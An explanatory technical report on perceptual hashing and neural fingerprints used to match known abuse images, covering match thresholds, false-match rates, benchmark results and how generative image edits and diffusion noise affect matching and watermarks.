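# Do perceptual hashing and content fingerprinting survive generative image transformations?

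## What are perceptual hashes and content fingerprints, and how does matching work?

Perceptual hashing recognises a picture from a short code computed from it. Online platforms use it mainly to find new copies of images that a reviewer has already judged illegal or abusive. These include child sexual abuse material (CSAM), terrorist propaganda, and images used in intimate image abuse, where someone shares or threatens to share a person's intimate images, real or fabricated, without consent. The codes of such images go onto a hash list, a shared database that many companies can consult. When a user uploads a picture, the platform computes its code in the same way and searches the list for a similar code. "Content fingerprint" is a broader term that also covers the codes and lists of numbers that neural networks compute from images.

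The platform never has to keep or look at the original image. Keeping it may itself be a crime, and looking at it harms the people whose job is to do so. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) estimate that Australian law enforcement staff have hundreds of thousands of repeat viewings of the same material each year because no tool recognised it. They call this estimate conservative.

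Hash lists can identify only known material, meaning images that someone has already confirmed and listed. Generative image models make known material harder to distinguish from new material because they can take a listed image and synthesise some or all of its pixels anew. Whether a platform still recognises the result depends on what information about the image the hash preserves.

### Exact copies and near copies

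A cryptographic hash function, such as MD5 or SHA-1, turns a file of any size into a short, random-looking code, and even the smallest change to the file changes the code completely. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator, notes that changing a single pixel in an image produces a new hash with no similarity to the old one. If two files have the same cryptographic hash, one can assume for practical purposes that they are identical.

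This strictness is a weakness when matching abuse images. Dalins and colleagues explain that as a file circulates, people add logos or text or convert it from JPEG to PNG, and the services that carry it re-encode it. A viewer still sees the same picture, but the file's MD5 code is entirely different, so a list of MD5 codes will not catch it.

A perceptual hash function, unlike a cryptographic one, is designed to give similar-looking images similar codes. It works on the picture as a viewer would see it, so the program has to decode and process the image first, whereas a cryptographic function just reads the bytes. This makes perceptual hashing slower. On a 2019 laptop, Dalins and colleagues could compute most perceptual hashes in about 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for MD5.

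### From a picture to a string of bits

Ofcom's paper gives a small worked example modelled on a simple function called aHash. The program converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it and lays a grid of five by five squares over it. It averages the brightness within each square, then gives the square a 1 if it is brighter than the average of all 25 and a 0 if it is darker. The squares in Ofcom's example, read row by row, give 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

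Averaging the brightness within each square discards colour and any detail smaller than the square, leaving a coarse map of the picture's light and dark areas. Saving the file at lower quality barely changes the average brightness of a large square, so the code mostly stays the same.

PDQ, which Facebook (now Meta) released as open-source software in 2019, is a more careful version of the same idea. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, credit an older public function, pHash, as its inspiration. Cole (2026), in *Similarity at scale*, an explainer from the cooperative Hypha, illustrates the sequence, which runs roughly like this:

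1. Shrink the image to fit within 512 by 512 pixels and keep only the brightness values.
2. Blur the result and shrink it again, to 64 by 64.
3. Apply a discrete cosine transform. This rewrites the grid of brightness values as a sum of waves, each with its own weight. Slow waves describe broad areas of light and shade; fast waves describe edges and texture.
4. Keep a 16 by 16 block of weights for slow waves, 256 numbers in all.
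5. Find the median of those numbers. Write a 1 for each weight above it and a 0 for each of the others.

PDQ outputs 256 bits, which fit into 64 hexadecimal characters. Because it cuts at the median, half the bits are always 1 and half are 0. Bits can therefore only flip in pairs, so two PDQ codes from reasonably detailed pictures differ in an even number of places. Dalins and colleagues saw this in their data.

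PDQ also computes a quality score (the Q in the name). An image that is mostly one flat colour has almost no structure for the hash to capture, so its hash can easily be close to that of another flat image. A low score means the platform should not rely on the hash.

### PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and neural fingerprints

PhotoDNA is older than PDQ and far more established in child protection. Microsoft developed it with Dartmouth College in 2009 and licenses it to technology companies and law enforcement. Like aHash, it divides the picture into squares, but according to Ofcom it measures roughly how strong the edges in each square are, rather than brightness. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, USENIX Security 2026) gives the length of PhotoDNA's codes as 1,152 bits and notes that Microsoft has published neither the exact algorithm nor the rule for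 deciding whether two codes are close enough to match.

Apple's NeuralHash, presented in 2021, uses a neural network where older functions use squares or waves. The network turns the image into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. A fixed set of planes divides that space, and the function records which side of each plane the point is on. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) describes this as one bit for each measurement; the finished code has 96 bits. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) shows a colour photograph and its black-and-white version with the same hash. Apple built the function to scan pictures being uploaded to its iCloud storage service. It withdrew that plan after strong criticism over privacy, but the function is still on its devices.

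A neural fingerprint is the list of numbers that such a network produces, or a code derived from it, so NeuralHash is both a perceptual hash and a neural fingerprint. Many neural fingerprints skip the conversion to bits, and programs compare the lists of numbers directly. Two networks from Meta's AI researchers, SSCD and DINOv2, appear repeatedly in the research. SSCD is built to find copies. Its training uses heavily altered versions of the same image, and adjusts the network until their fingerprints are close together and those of other images are far away. DINOv2 is a general-purpose image model that was not trained to find copies, and its numbers reflect what a picture shows. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, note that this helps when a copy's geometry differs greatly from the original's, but risks matching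 two different photographs of the same object.

PDQ and PhotoDNA do not identify what an image shows, a point people often misunderstand. Ofcom stresses that perceptual hashing measures the similarity of images, not of the things in them. In its example, two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may well match, while two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not.

For abuse images, this has two consequences. A second photograph of the same child, taken from another angle, is new material even if the first is on every list. And a harmless picture can match a listed one if its light and dark areas happen to fall in the same places. A person judged the listed image to be illegal when it was added to the list. The code doesn't record that judgement, and the software only finds pictures that resemble the listed image.

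### Hamming distance and the match threshold

The usual measure of distance between two bit strings is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. If a listed image has the eight-bit code 10110010 and an upload has 10010011, the codes differ in the third and eighth positions, so the distance is 2.

Whether that is a match depends on the match threshold, the largest difference the platform accepts. This upload matches with a threshold of 2 but not with a threshold of 1. In symbols, an upload *x* matches if the list contains some hash *h* for which *d*(*H*(*x*), *h*) ≤ *t*, where *H* is the hash function, *d* the distance and *t* the threshold. Researchers use other distances for PhotoDNA and neural fingerprints, such as the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, but the rule has the same form.

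Two PDQ codes can differ by 0 to 256 bits. Codes picked at random differ by 128 bits on average, or half the total, and PDQ's makers suggest treating a difference of 30 bits or fewer as a confident match. In Cole's example, a strongly compressed copy differs from the original by 2 bits, and a quite different picture differs by 120.

A threshold set well below the average distance between unrelated pictures can still produce false matches, because a few rare pairs fall far below that average. McKeown and Buchanan examined the spread of these distances for several hash functions on a million Flickr photographs in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022). PDQ's distances clustered very tightly, which they interpreted as a deliberate choice to limit false matches at scale.

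### Misses against false matches

A miss is an altered copy of a listed image that the system fails to match. A false match is an unrelated image that the system matches to a listed one. Raising the threshold reduces misses but increases false matches, and lowering it does the opposite. Ofcom lets the choice depend on context, so one platform may accept more misses to protect innocent users from false matches, while another may accept more false matches to reduce misses.

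How much a false match matters depends heavily on the length of the list. Let *N* be the number of listed images, and *p* the chance that an unrelated upload falls within the threshold of any one of them. The platform compares each upload with all *N* entries, so the expected number of false matches per upload is

*N* × *p*.

For ten million listed images and a *p* of one in a billion, this comes to 0.01, or one false match for every hundred innocent uploads. A service that receives a million pictures a day would get about 10,000 false matches a day, which is a serious workload for the people who check them. The number also grows with the list, even if the hash function stays the same.

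In practice, *p* is higher than it would be if PDQ's bits were random, because real pictures share features such as horizons, plain backgrounds and centred faces, which give their codes shared structure. If each bit were an independent coin toss, the chance of two unrelated codes differing by 30 bits or fewer would be less than one in 10^37, too small to make false matches likely on a list of any realistic length.

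Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured the effect by hashing about 200,000 unmodified photographs of celebrities' faces and the same number of pictures without people. They found twelve cases of different images sharing a NeuralHash among the faces and none among the other pictures. They calculate that the 96-bit code does no better on faces than an ideal code of about 31 bits, which puts *p* at roughly 0.6 in a billion. The example above, which used one in a billion, is therefore plausible, at least for faces. The value of *p* depends on the kind of pictures people upload as well as on the hash function.

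Their PhotoDNA figures show this trade-off. They tested the faces at both ends of a range of thresholds that earlier research had recommended. Moving from the strictest threshold to the loosest reduced the misses among near-identical pictures from about 24% to 18%, but multiplied *p* by about thirty. For a collection of ten million images, they estimate that 0.05% would collide with some other image at the strict setting and 1.6% at the loose one, which matches *N* × *p*. The strict figure is based on a single colliding pair, so it could easily be a few times too high or too low. The celebrity portraits are also a narrow substitute for real abuse material, which the researchers had asked to test on but had not been able to.

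Policy documents cite a much more reassuring number. The European Commission reported in 2023 that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was at most one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who created PhotoDNA with Microsoft, but found no explanation there of how he arrived at it. A false-match rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to each comparison or each image checked. As a chance per comparison, one in 50 billion is within a factor of three of their strict-setting estimate for faces. As a chance per image checked, which is how Microsoft, Farid and a US child protection body phrased the original requirement in 2008, it would be too low by a factor of about 25 million on a list of ten million.

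For registries that trace where a picture came from, Kazempourradi and colleagues call for a false-match probability *p* of one in ten million or lower per comparison once the registry holds millions of items. At ten million entries, that upper limit would still produce one false match per upload on average. A list whose matches can lead to a police report needs a far smaller *p* or a further check after the match, and operators tend to want both.

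### How hash lists are built and what follows a match

The child protection body behind the 2008 requirement was the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit that also receives reports of CSAM from the American technology industry. Its hash list dates from 2003. The list grew by 1.4 million hashes in 2021 and held more than five million when Ofcom described it in November 2022.

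The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps another hash list. Its analysts assess images and videos one at a time, and its software hashes those they judge criminal. Companies and police forces receive the hashes and, as IWF points out, can use them to find the images without viewing them. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, the analysts assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025 and added 317,101 of them to the list, which held 3,224,085 hashes by the end of the year. Fifty-four member organisations subscribed.

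The UK's Revenge Porn Helpline has run StopNCII since December 2021 for adults who fear that an intimate image will spread. The user computes the image's hash on their own device, using PDQ for a picture or MD5 for a video, and uploads only the hash. No reviewer can confirm the image beforehand, so moderators at a participating platform check the matching image after the platform finds it. In November 2022, the participating platforms were Facebook and Instagram.

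Many companies can usually query a hash list, but only a few trusted organisations can add to it. Outsiders can do little to audit the entries, because the original images are often illegal to possess. Platforms also have a strong reason to keep using old hash functions after better ones exist. Ofcom knew of no way to convert hashes from one function to another, so switching requires someone to hash the original images again. If nobody kept the originals, the list has to be rebuilt from scratch.

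Platforms respond to matches in different ways. The IWF offers smaller companies a ready-made checking tool, Image Intercept, which combines PhotoDNA with cryptographic hashes. IFTAS's *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025) says the tool blocks a matching file before the service stores or shares it. IWF's *Image Intercept* reports that in 2025 the tool compared 12,607,541 images and videos with the list and produced 16,339 confirmed matches. If *p* were one in a billion and every file went through perceptual matching against a list of 3.2 million entries, the formula would give about 40,000 false matches, or about two and a half for every confirmed match.

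Apple's abandoned design went furthest in guarding against such errors. Apple could not have decrypted anything until an account passed a set number of matching pictures, which its engineers put at around 30. A person would then have reviewed the matches before Apple closed the account and reported it to NCMEC. This second threshold is a number of pictures, whereas the match threshold is a number of differing bits, and it made a false accusation much less likely than a false match. It would also have let through anyone with fewer than the set number of listed images, even if the copies were exact.

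## How well do they recognise copies altered in ordinary ways?

When people share pictures, messaging apps compress them, websites shrink them, and users crop them or add captions. Perceptual hashes and neural fingerprints handle some of these changes almost perfectly and others badly, depending mostly on whether the contents of the picture stay in the same place within the frame. This performance is the baseline for judging generative edits. If a system already misses half of the copies altered in ordinary ways, missing half of the AI-edited ones would not show that generative edits are harder to recognise.

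### A test on 98,985 product photographs

The most detailed recent figures come from a benchmark that Kazempourradi and colleagues published in October 2026. They designed it for content provenance, in which a signed record of a picture's origin is attached to the file. If a platform strips the record, anyone with the stripped copy can compute its fingerprint and look for the record in a registry. This is technically the same task as searching a hash list, but a false match in a registry links the picture to the wrong origin record, whereas one on a hash list may put an innocent user under suspicion.

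The registry held 98,985 product photographs from a public collection of marketplace listings. Of these, 5,000 were the registered originals and the rest were distractors. The researchers took 2,000 of the originals and made 35 altered versions of each. The alterations included compression, resizing, cropping, rotation and other geometric changes, changes to brightness and colour, text and other overlays, and two chains of changes that imitate sharing on social media and rephotographing a picture. Together with the 2,000 unaltered originals, these versions made 72,000 queries.

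The test on these queries covered 21 image methods, from aHash to DINOv2, but not PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA only for child-safety work, and the available copy of NeuralHash's network was extracted from an Apple device. PDQ is therefore the tested function that matters most for existing hash lists.

To set each method's match threshold, the researchers took product photographs with no counterpart in the registry, altered them in the same ways, and compared all 27,684 resulting queries with every entry, giving about 2.7 billion pairs of unrelated pictures. They set the threshold so that one pair in ten million, or about 274 pairs, would pass. By the formula *N* × *p*, a registry of this size should then produce about one false match per hundred unrelated queries. The results were roughly as predicted on a second set of unrelated photographs, which the researchers had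 not used to set the thresholds. PDQ produced a false match for 1.0% of queries, and the smaller of two versions of DINOv2 did so for 0.7%.

A copy counted as detected only if its true original was the closest entry in the registry and also passed the threshold.

| Method | Type | Original ranked first | Copy detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 challenge winner | Neural, trained to find copies | 91.9% | 75.5% |
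| SSCD | Neural, trained to find copies | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2-B | Neural, general purpose | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| PDQ | Perceptual hash | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| aHash | Perceptual hash | 50.3% | 0% |

The "2021 challenge winner" is the network that won the fingerprint track of the Image Similarity Challenge, a public contest in recognising altered copies. DINOv2-B is the larger of the two DINOv2 versions. Even the challenge winner missed about one copy in four, and PDQ missed half.

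### Closest is not always close enough

Every method in the table ranks the right original first more often than it detects the copy. To rank first, the original only has to be closer to the query than the other 98,984 entries are. For example, if an altered copy's similarity to its original has fallen to 0.6, on a scale where identical pictures score 1, the original still ranks first if nothing else in the registry scores above 0.5.

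The threshold, however, depends on the most similar unrelated pairs anywhere in the calibration data. If enough pairs of nearly identical phone cases score 0.7, the threshold must be higher than that, and the copy at 0.6 is missed. These scores are invented, but phone cases with the same artwork were a problem in the registry.

A platform can't rely on ranking alone, because every upload has a closest entry on the hash list, but almost none of the uploads are copies of a listed image.

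aHash ranked the right original first for half of the queries but detected none of them. Its codes have only 64 bits, and so many unrelated product photographs share a code that accepting only identical codes would still match more than one unrelated pair in ten million. OpenCLIP, a network trained to link pictures with captions, has a milder form of this problem. It ranked the original first for 86.4% of queries but detected only 35.6%. It responds to what a picture shows, and many pictures in a marketplace show nearly the same thing.

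A single threshold also has to work for very different kinds of picture. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on an open training dataset, describes a search for duplicates that used one cut-off chosen by hand. Charts with the same template but different numbers scored just above the cut-off and were wrongly matched, while some hand drawings scored just below it and were missed.

A long hash list needs a stricter threshold than the benchmark's, and tightening the threshold means missing some more copies. When Kazempourradi and colleagues lowered the false-match rate to one in a hundred million, SSCD's detection rate fell from 71.2% to 69.7%, and the smaller DINOv2 model's fell from 61.2% to 57.1%. They had too few unrelated pictures to test a stricter rate.

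### How far the percentages carry over to real uploads

The detection rates are averages over alterations that the researchers chose, with each alteration counted equally. People don't upload altered pictures in those proportions. On a platform where nine in ten recirculated copies had only been compressed or resized, and the rest resembled the benchmark's mix, PDQ would catch about 95% overall if it caught practically all of the simple copies. On a platform full of collages and screenshots, it could do much worse than 49.5%. The order of the methods is better evidence than the percentages.

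Product photographs are also unusual in that many have white backgrounds and sellers reuse one design across dozens of listings. The researchers removed such near-copies from the distractors and the unrelated queries before scoring. When they left them in, no method detected more than 24% of copies, because the threshold then had to separate pictures that differ only in colour or mounting. The figures after the clean-up are more relevant for a hash list, since a recoloured version of an abuse image is still an abuse image and a match to it is welcome.

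As a check, the researchers repeated the test on a sample from the 2021 challenge's own dataset, which has more varied photographs. The methods ranked in broadly the same order, but the gaps between them changed. On a standard measure of retrieval quality that runs from 0 to 1, the challenge winner scored 0.92 and the smaller DINOv2 scored 0.44, compared with 0.82 and 0.70 on product photographs. The winner and SSCD had both trained on the challenge's data, using the same software library of alterations that the contest used to make its test copies. Scores from that dataset, which much of the research literature uses, therefore make the specialised networks look further ahead than they are on other pictures.

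All three researchers work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software. The company made none of the tested methods, and the scripts and the results for each query are public. Its business gives it an interest in the conclusion that a service needs several layers of recognition, but the individual detection rates don't obviously favour the company.

### Compression, scaling and colour

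When a copy differed only in compression, size, or moderate changes of brightness and colour, nearly every method in the benchmark ranked the original first almost every time. Perceptual hashes handle these changes well because they first shrink every picture to a standard size and ignore fine detail.

Making the whole picture evenly brighter adds a constant to every pixel, which does not change the weights of the rising and falling waves in PDQ's calculation. Raising the contrast multiplies all the weights and their median by the same factor, so each weight stays on the same side of the median and the hash's ones and zeros do not change. In practice, very bright areas hit the top of the scale and flatten out, which alters some of the pattern, but most of it survives.

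Older studies agree. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, whose journal version appeared in 2023, made seven variants of each of 250,000 photographs, drawn from its set of a million Flickr images, and measured how far each variant's hash was from the original's. On average, scaling and heavy JPEG compression changed the hashes only a little for PDQ, NeuralHash and the other functions. But for almost every combination of function and alteration, at least one photograph had a variant whose hash was far from the original's.

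That study did not include PhotoDNA because the researchers had no access to it. The fullest public test is *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024), from the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. It used 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, chosen because they are easy to confuse, and 160,000 everyday photographs. PhotoDNA handled compression and scaling very well. It shrinks every picture to 26 by 26 pixels before measuring any edges, so resizing has little effect. At the thresholds Steinebach considered a good compromise, it recognised around 99% of copies for many ordinary operations and matched no unrelated pictures.

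He expected real services to need stricter settings, because they check billions of pictures against far longer lists than his. The 99% also calls for some caution because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found much higher miss rates, 18% to 24%, with celebrity portraits that they had not altered themselves. Copies found on the web may have gone through several operations, while laboratory tests apply one known operation to a clean file. The faces may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons.

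Steinebach also found that photographs taken moments apart could match each other, such as shots of the same giraffes with their heads in different positions. With abuse material, such matches may help an investigator find the rest of a series, but they also flag pictures that no reviewer has confirmed.

### Cropping, rotation and other changes of geometry

A perceptual hash describes how light and dark areas are arranged in the frame. After a picture is cropped, the program stretches or shrinks the remainder to its standard size, which slightly changes the position and size of every object. Each square or wave then measures a different part of the scene. Rotating or mirroring the picture also moves the light and dark areas, though a person still sees the same photograph in all three cases.

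The benchmark's methods differed on ordinary alterations. PDQ and the other hashes missed many copies whose geometry had changed, while SSCD, DINOv2 and the challenge winner recognised most of them. SSCD was trained on such alterations, and although DINOv2 wasn't, it responds to what a picture shows, which a slight rotation doesn't change.

The earlier studies show the same weakness in older functions. In the million-image study, geometric changes pushed the distances between originals and their copies towards those between unrelated pictures for several hashes. NeuralHash, the only function in that study to use a neural network, was the least affected overall. Unexpectedly, adding borders also made some functions produce more similar hashes for *unrelated* pictures, because every bordered picture had the same strip around it. The same alteration can therefore cause both misses and false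 matches.

Steinebach found that PhotoDNA resists cropping only within narrow limits, despite its public reputation for doing so. Recognising images with more than slight crops required a threshold so loose that false matches became common. He quotes a claim, attributed to NCMEC, that PhotoDNA misses fewer than 2% of copies and makes fewer than one false match in a trillion, but he considers those rates unrealistic when the alterations include cropping. The version he tested also did not align mirrored or rotated pictures, though he notes that Microsoft announced an update for both in June 2023.

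Aligning a copy with the original takes little computation when there are few possible orientations. A program can compute PDQ codes for all eight combinations of flips and quarter turns, and compare each with the list. In the benchmark, this raised PDQ's detection rate from 49.5% to 54.6% at the same rate of false matches per comparison. It doesn't help with crops or rotations by other angles, because there are too many possibilities to try them all.

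Choosing a looser threshold doesn't solve the problem either. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes removing duplicates from a collection of pictures for training image generators. The team first compared web addresses and used pHash, the older relative of PDQ, which together removed about 21.6 million duplicates. Flipped and cropped copies remained. Their pHash distances overlapped with those of unrelated pictures, so any threshold loose enough to catch them would also have removed some unrelated pictures. A second pass with SSCD removed another 5.2 million near-duplicates. It used a threshold at which SSCD's makers estimate that one reported match in ten is wrong. That error rate was acceptable because each false match removed only one training picture, but it would be too high for a platform that reports users to the police.

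Hash lists still rely on PDQ and PhotoDNA, even though neural fingerprints handle geometric changes much better. Licensing is one obstacle to switching, because SSCD and the challenge winner were trained on data that is free only for non-commercial research. The existing lists are another, because the original images would have to be hashed again. Computing cost is not an obstacle. Kazempourradi and colleagues put the cost of fingerprinting a million pictures at about $1.29 with PDQ, $0.66 with the smaller DINOv2 and $2.81 with the challenge winner.

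### Overlays and pictures inside pictures

Many methods tolerate a small caption or logo, which leaves most of the picture unchanged. Matching is much harder when the listed picture becomes part of a larger one, such as a collage or a screenshot with menus around it. A single fingerprint describes the whole image, most of which is now other material. Every method in the benchmark performed poorly on such copies, including the networks that handled cropping well.

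In *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*, Lu, Nie and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this difficulty to training. The training data usually shows only that two pictures share content, so the network has to infer where the shared part is. Their method records where each pixel goes as the software alters a training picture. Training then rewards the network for linking each small patch of the copy to the patches of the original it came from, in proportion to how much they overlap.

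They trained two kinds of system in this way. A descriptor computes a fingerprint for each picture separately, as hash matching requires, while a matcher takes two pictures together and decides whether one is a copy of the other. On the 2021 challenge's dataset, with the threshold set so that nine in ten reported matches were correct, the descriptor found 68.4% of copies and the matcher 83.9%. A platform can't use the matcher, however, because it needs the listed picture itself and the platform has only the picture's hash.

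Another approach is to cut each upload into regions and fingerprint each one. The leading entries in the 2021 challenge did something like this. Lu and colleagues object that it takes more computing and adds errors from whatever method chooses the regions. It also multiplies the comparisons, so with ten regions per upload and the same threshold, the expected number of false matches would rise about tenfold.

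Even a stored original might not help much. Kazempourradi and colleagues added a second check to DINOv2 and PDQ that looked for matching local details, such as corners and edges, in the query and the registered photograph. At the same level of false matches, the smaller DINOv2 detected 60.9% of copies with the check and 61.2% without it. Many of the remaining false matches were near-copies from the catalogue, whose local details also matched. The check might help more in a collection with fewer near-copies.

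These percentages are all for pictures that were changed as a whole or had material placed over them. The researchers separately scored partial edits, deliberate attacks and attempts to reconstruct pictures from fingerprints.

### Adding an invisible watermark

An invisible watermark, a signal hidden in a picture's pixels before release, gives a second way to recognise a copy. A detector reads a key from the signal, whether or not the picture still resembles anything in the registry. The benchmark's researchers marked their registered photographs with TrustMark, an open method, and then altered the marked copies in the same ways. The detector recovered the right key from 62% of copies, and the smaller DINOv2 model identified 61%. At least one of the two methods succeeded for 69%.

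If the watermark and the fingerprint had failed independently, their combined coverage would have been about 85%. It was much lower because they tend to fail on the same copies. Large geometric changes defeated both, as did overlays that shrink the picture into a corner of another. The watermark improved coverage where noise or simulated re-photographing had disturbed the fingerprint, and the fingerprint helped where a small shift had prevented the detector from finding the watermark. With the challenge winner in place of DINOv2, combined coverage was 78%.

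The 69% includes every copy that either method could have recognised. A working service would also have to handle false readings, since TrustMark's detector reported a valid key for 2.7% of queries with unmarked, unregistered pictures. Checking each key against the registry should remove most of these. Embedding the watermark also alters the picture slightly, and with some methods this changed the fingerprint enough to cause a miss. The researchers therefore advise services to fingerprint the marked version, since that is the one they publish.

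Watermarking can't provide most of this gain for known abuse images, because the watermark has to be in the image before it circulates, and the images on today's hash lists mostly came from people who had no reason to add one. Watermarks could help with images from a camera or generator that marks everything it produces.

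## How does a generative edit differ from compression or cropping?

Compression, cropping and other ordinary changes derive the copy's pixels directly from the original's. A generative edit synthesises new pixels, using the original as a guide. A fingerprint can match only the features of the original that the edit preserves, and these vary greatly between kinds of edit.

### How an image-to-image diffusion model works

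Many current editors are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Engineers train such a model by adding random noise to a huge number of pictures and having a neural network predict the noise, so that a program can subtract it. Repeating this step many times can turn pure noise into a plausible picture. In its basic form, editing starts from an existing picture instead:

1. An encoder compresses the picture into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers.
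2. The program mixes random noise into the latent.
3. The network removes the noise in small steps, and a text instruction steers each step.
4. A decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels.

If *z*₀ is the original latent, the noisy version is

*z* = √*a* · *z*₀ + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*,

where *ε* is random noise and *a* runs from 1 (no noise) down to 0 (nothing but noise).

In *SDEdit*, Meng, He and colleagues (2021) applied this procedure directly to pixels to turn rough coloured strokes into realistic pictures with the same layout. More noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the strokes, and with enough noise the output was a random realistic picture. They also proved that the pixel distance between input and output has an upper limit, which rises with the noise. This limit doesn't translate into a number of differing hash bits.

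Coarse layout outlasts fine detail in this process because the noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, while a photograph has most of its strength in the low ones, which carry the layout. The noise therefore obscures the texture, carried by the high frequencies, first (earlier work summarised in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, 2024). The network then has to generate new texture, but the broad areas of light and shade still guide it.

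Many newer editors also give the network a noise-free copy of the original. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) feeds the encoded original to the network alongside the noisy latent at every step. Its training set contained more than 450,000 generated examples, such as a girl riding a horse paired with the same girl riding a dragon. The method that produced these pairs kept the two images similar, so the network learned mostly from edits that leave the composition in place.

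*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that holds the encoded original as a separate block next to the picture it is generating. The network is trained to produce the target picture in each training pair, with no separate term for staying close to the original. The model can therefore leave a scene where it is or show its subject from behind, depending on the instruction. *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026) describes an editor from September 2026 that also supplies the encoded original as context.

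Passing an image through a generative model's encoder and decoder changes its pixels, even with no added noise and no editing instruction. Batifol and colleagues tested five encoder-decoder pairs on 4,096 photographs and compared the outputs with the originals. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 25.0 to 31.1 decibels, which corresponds to typical pixel errors of about 5.6% and 2.8% of the full brightness range, respectively.

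### What each kind of edit leaves to match

Fingerprints use coarse layout (the arrangement of broad light and dark areas), local detail (edges and texture) and subject matter. PDQ and PhotoDNA both shrink the picture first, so they capture mostly coarse layout. Even the finest pattern PDQ keeps has only about eight cycles of light and dark across the frame. DINOv2 relies mainly on subject matter. The expectations below are based on what each fingerprint captures, and finding the actual miss rates requires measurement.

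A reconstruction is an output that looks unchanged to a viewer. Its fine texture is new, but it keeps the layout and subject, which perceptual hashes and neural fingerprints use for matching.

Enhancement adds detail that the original lacked, for example when a model sharpens a blurred face or enlarges a small picture. Most of that detail is too fine to affect a perceptual hash. Relighting can affect the hash because a new light source shifts the bright and dark areas without moving anything in the scene.

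Other edits replace only one region. Meng and colleagues describe a mask that keeps the rest of the picture identical to the input. In a hash built on squares, such as aHash, the edit affects the squares it covers and may flip the bits of a few others by shifting the overall average. Each of PDQ's waves spans the whole frame, so a change anywhere can shift all the weights, though a bit flips only if its weight crosses the median. The size of the region matters more than whether the edit is called local. Batifol and colleagues count replacing the background behind a subject as "local editing", and that can alter most of the frame while leaving the subject for a neural fingerprint to recognise.

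Restyling can keep objects in place while changing the light and dark tones that a perceptual hash depends on. *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation* (2022) presents a method that can turn a sketch or an animation into a realistic picture while preserving its semantic layout, meaning where the objects and their parts are. If a daytime street becomes a night scene, the buildings stay in place, but the sky goes from one of the brightest areas to one of the darkest. A perceptual hash has much more to match when the restyled picture keeps roughly the same tones. Neural fingerprints may be able to use the subject and its arrangement whether or not the tones change.

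Recomposition shows the same subject in a new place, in a new pose or from a new viewpoint. In one of Batifol and colleagues' examples, a portrait of a woman becomes a selfie in the streets of Freiburg. Clothes and facial features may recur, but at different positions and sizes, and little of the original arrangement of light and dark remains. To match the two images, a fingerprint of the whole picture would have to rely on subject matter.

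Finally, a model can make an entirely new image in which only a person's identity carries over from the original. Batifol and colleagues tested how well their model preserves faces by comparing face-recognition fingerprints from before and after the edit. A comparison like that could link a new picture to a person in a listed image, but it would also link every ordinary photograph of that person, because it identifies people rather than copies of an image.

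### Why surviving compression doesn't mean surviving an edit

The theory on this question concerns invisible watermarks and comes from two March 2026 papers, *Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues) and *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (Gu, Tang and colleagues). The papers share two authors, so the second is not independent support for the first. Both treat an edit as a random transformation and analyze how much of a hidden message can survive it. This argument is their contribution, since the survival rates in their tables are explicitly hypothetical.

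A watermarked picture is the original *x* plus a faint pattern *s* with strength *γ*. After the noising step it becomes

√*a* · (*x* + *γs*) + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*.

The ratio of the pattern's power to the noise's power is therefore *γ*²*a* / (1 − *a*). The designer has to keep *γ* small so that nobody sees the pattern, and the editor may need a lot of noise to make a substantial change. Designers train watermarks to withstand compression, resizing, blur and mild noise, all of which preserve much of the pixel information. That training does not prepare a watermark for a process that adds strong noise and then synthesises the picture again.

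No later step can restore information about the message that the noisy version has lost, a general result called the data processing inequality. From this, Qi and colleagues derive a limit on how much of the message the edited picture can contain:

information ≤ (*d*/2) · log(1 + *γ*²*a* / (1 − *a*)),

where *d* is the number of pixel values. As *a* approaches 0, so does the limit, and a detector can only guess.

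The second half of the argument is that the network tends to remove faint patterns that natural pictures lack, because it has learned to produce natural-looking pictures and such patterns resemble noise. Qi and colleagues formalise this by assuming that each step shrinks the difference between the marked and unmarked versions by a factor *ρ* below 1, so at most *ρⁿ* of the difference remains after *n* steps.

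The information limit is looser than the paper's description of failure as "inevitable" suggests. The paper's proposed tests use 512 by 512 pixel pictures, a 96-bit message and a 40-decibel watermark, which typically changes each pixel by 1% of the brightness range. With equal parts picture and noise (*a* = ½) and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the watermark has 0.0004 times the power of the noise. But a detector can pool 786,432 pixel values, and the formula gives a limit of about 227 bits, more than twice the length of the message. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out full recovery at that noise level. Most editors add noise to the latent, which has far fewer values, so the limit could be much tighter there.

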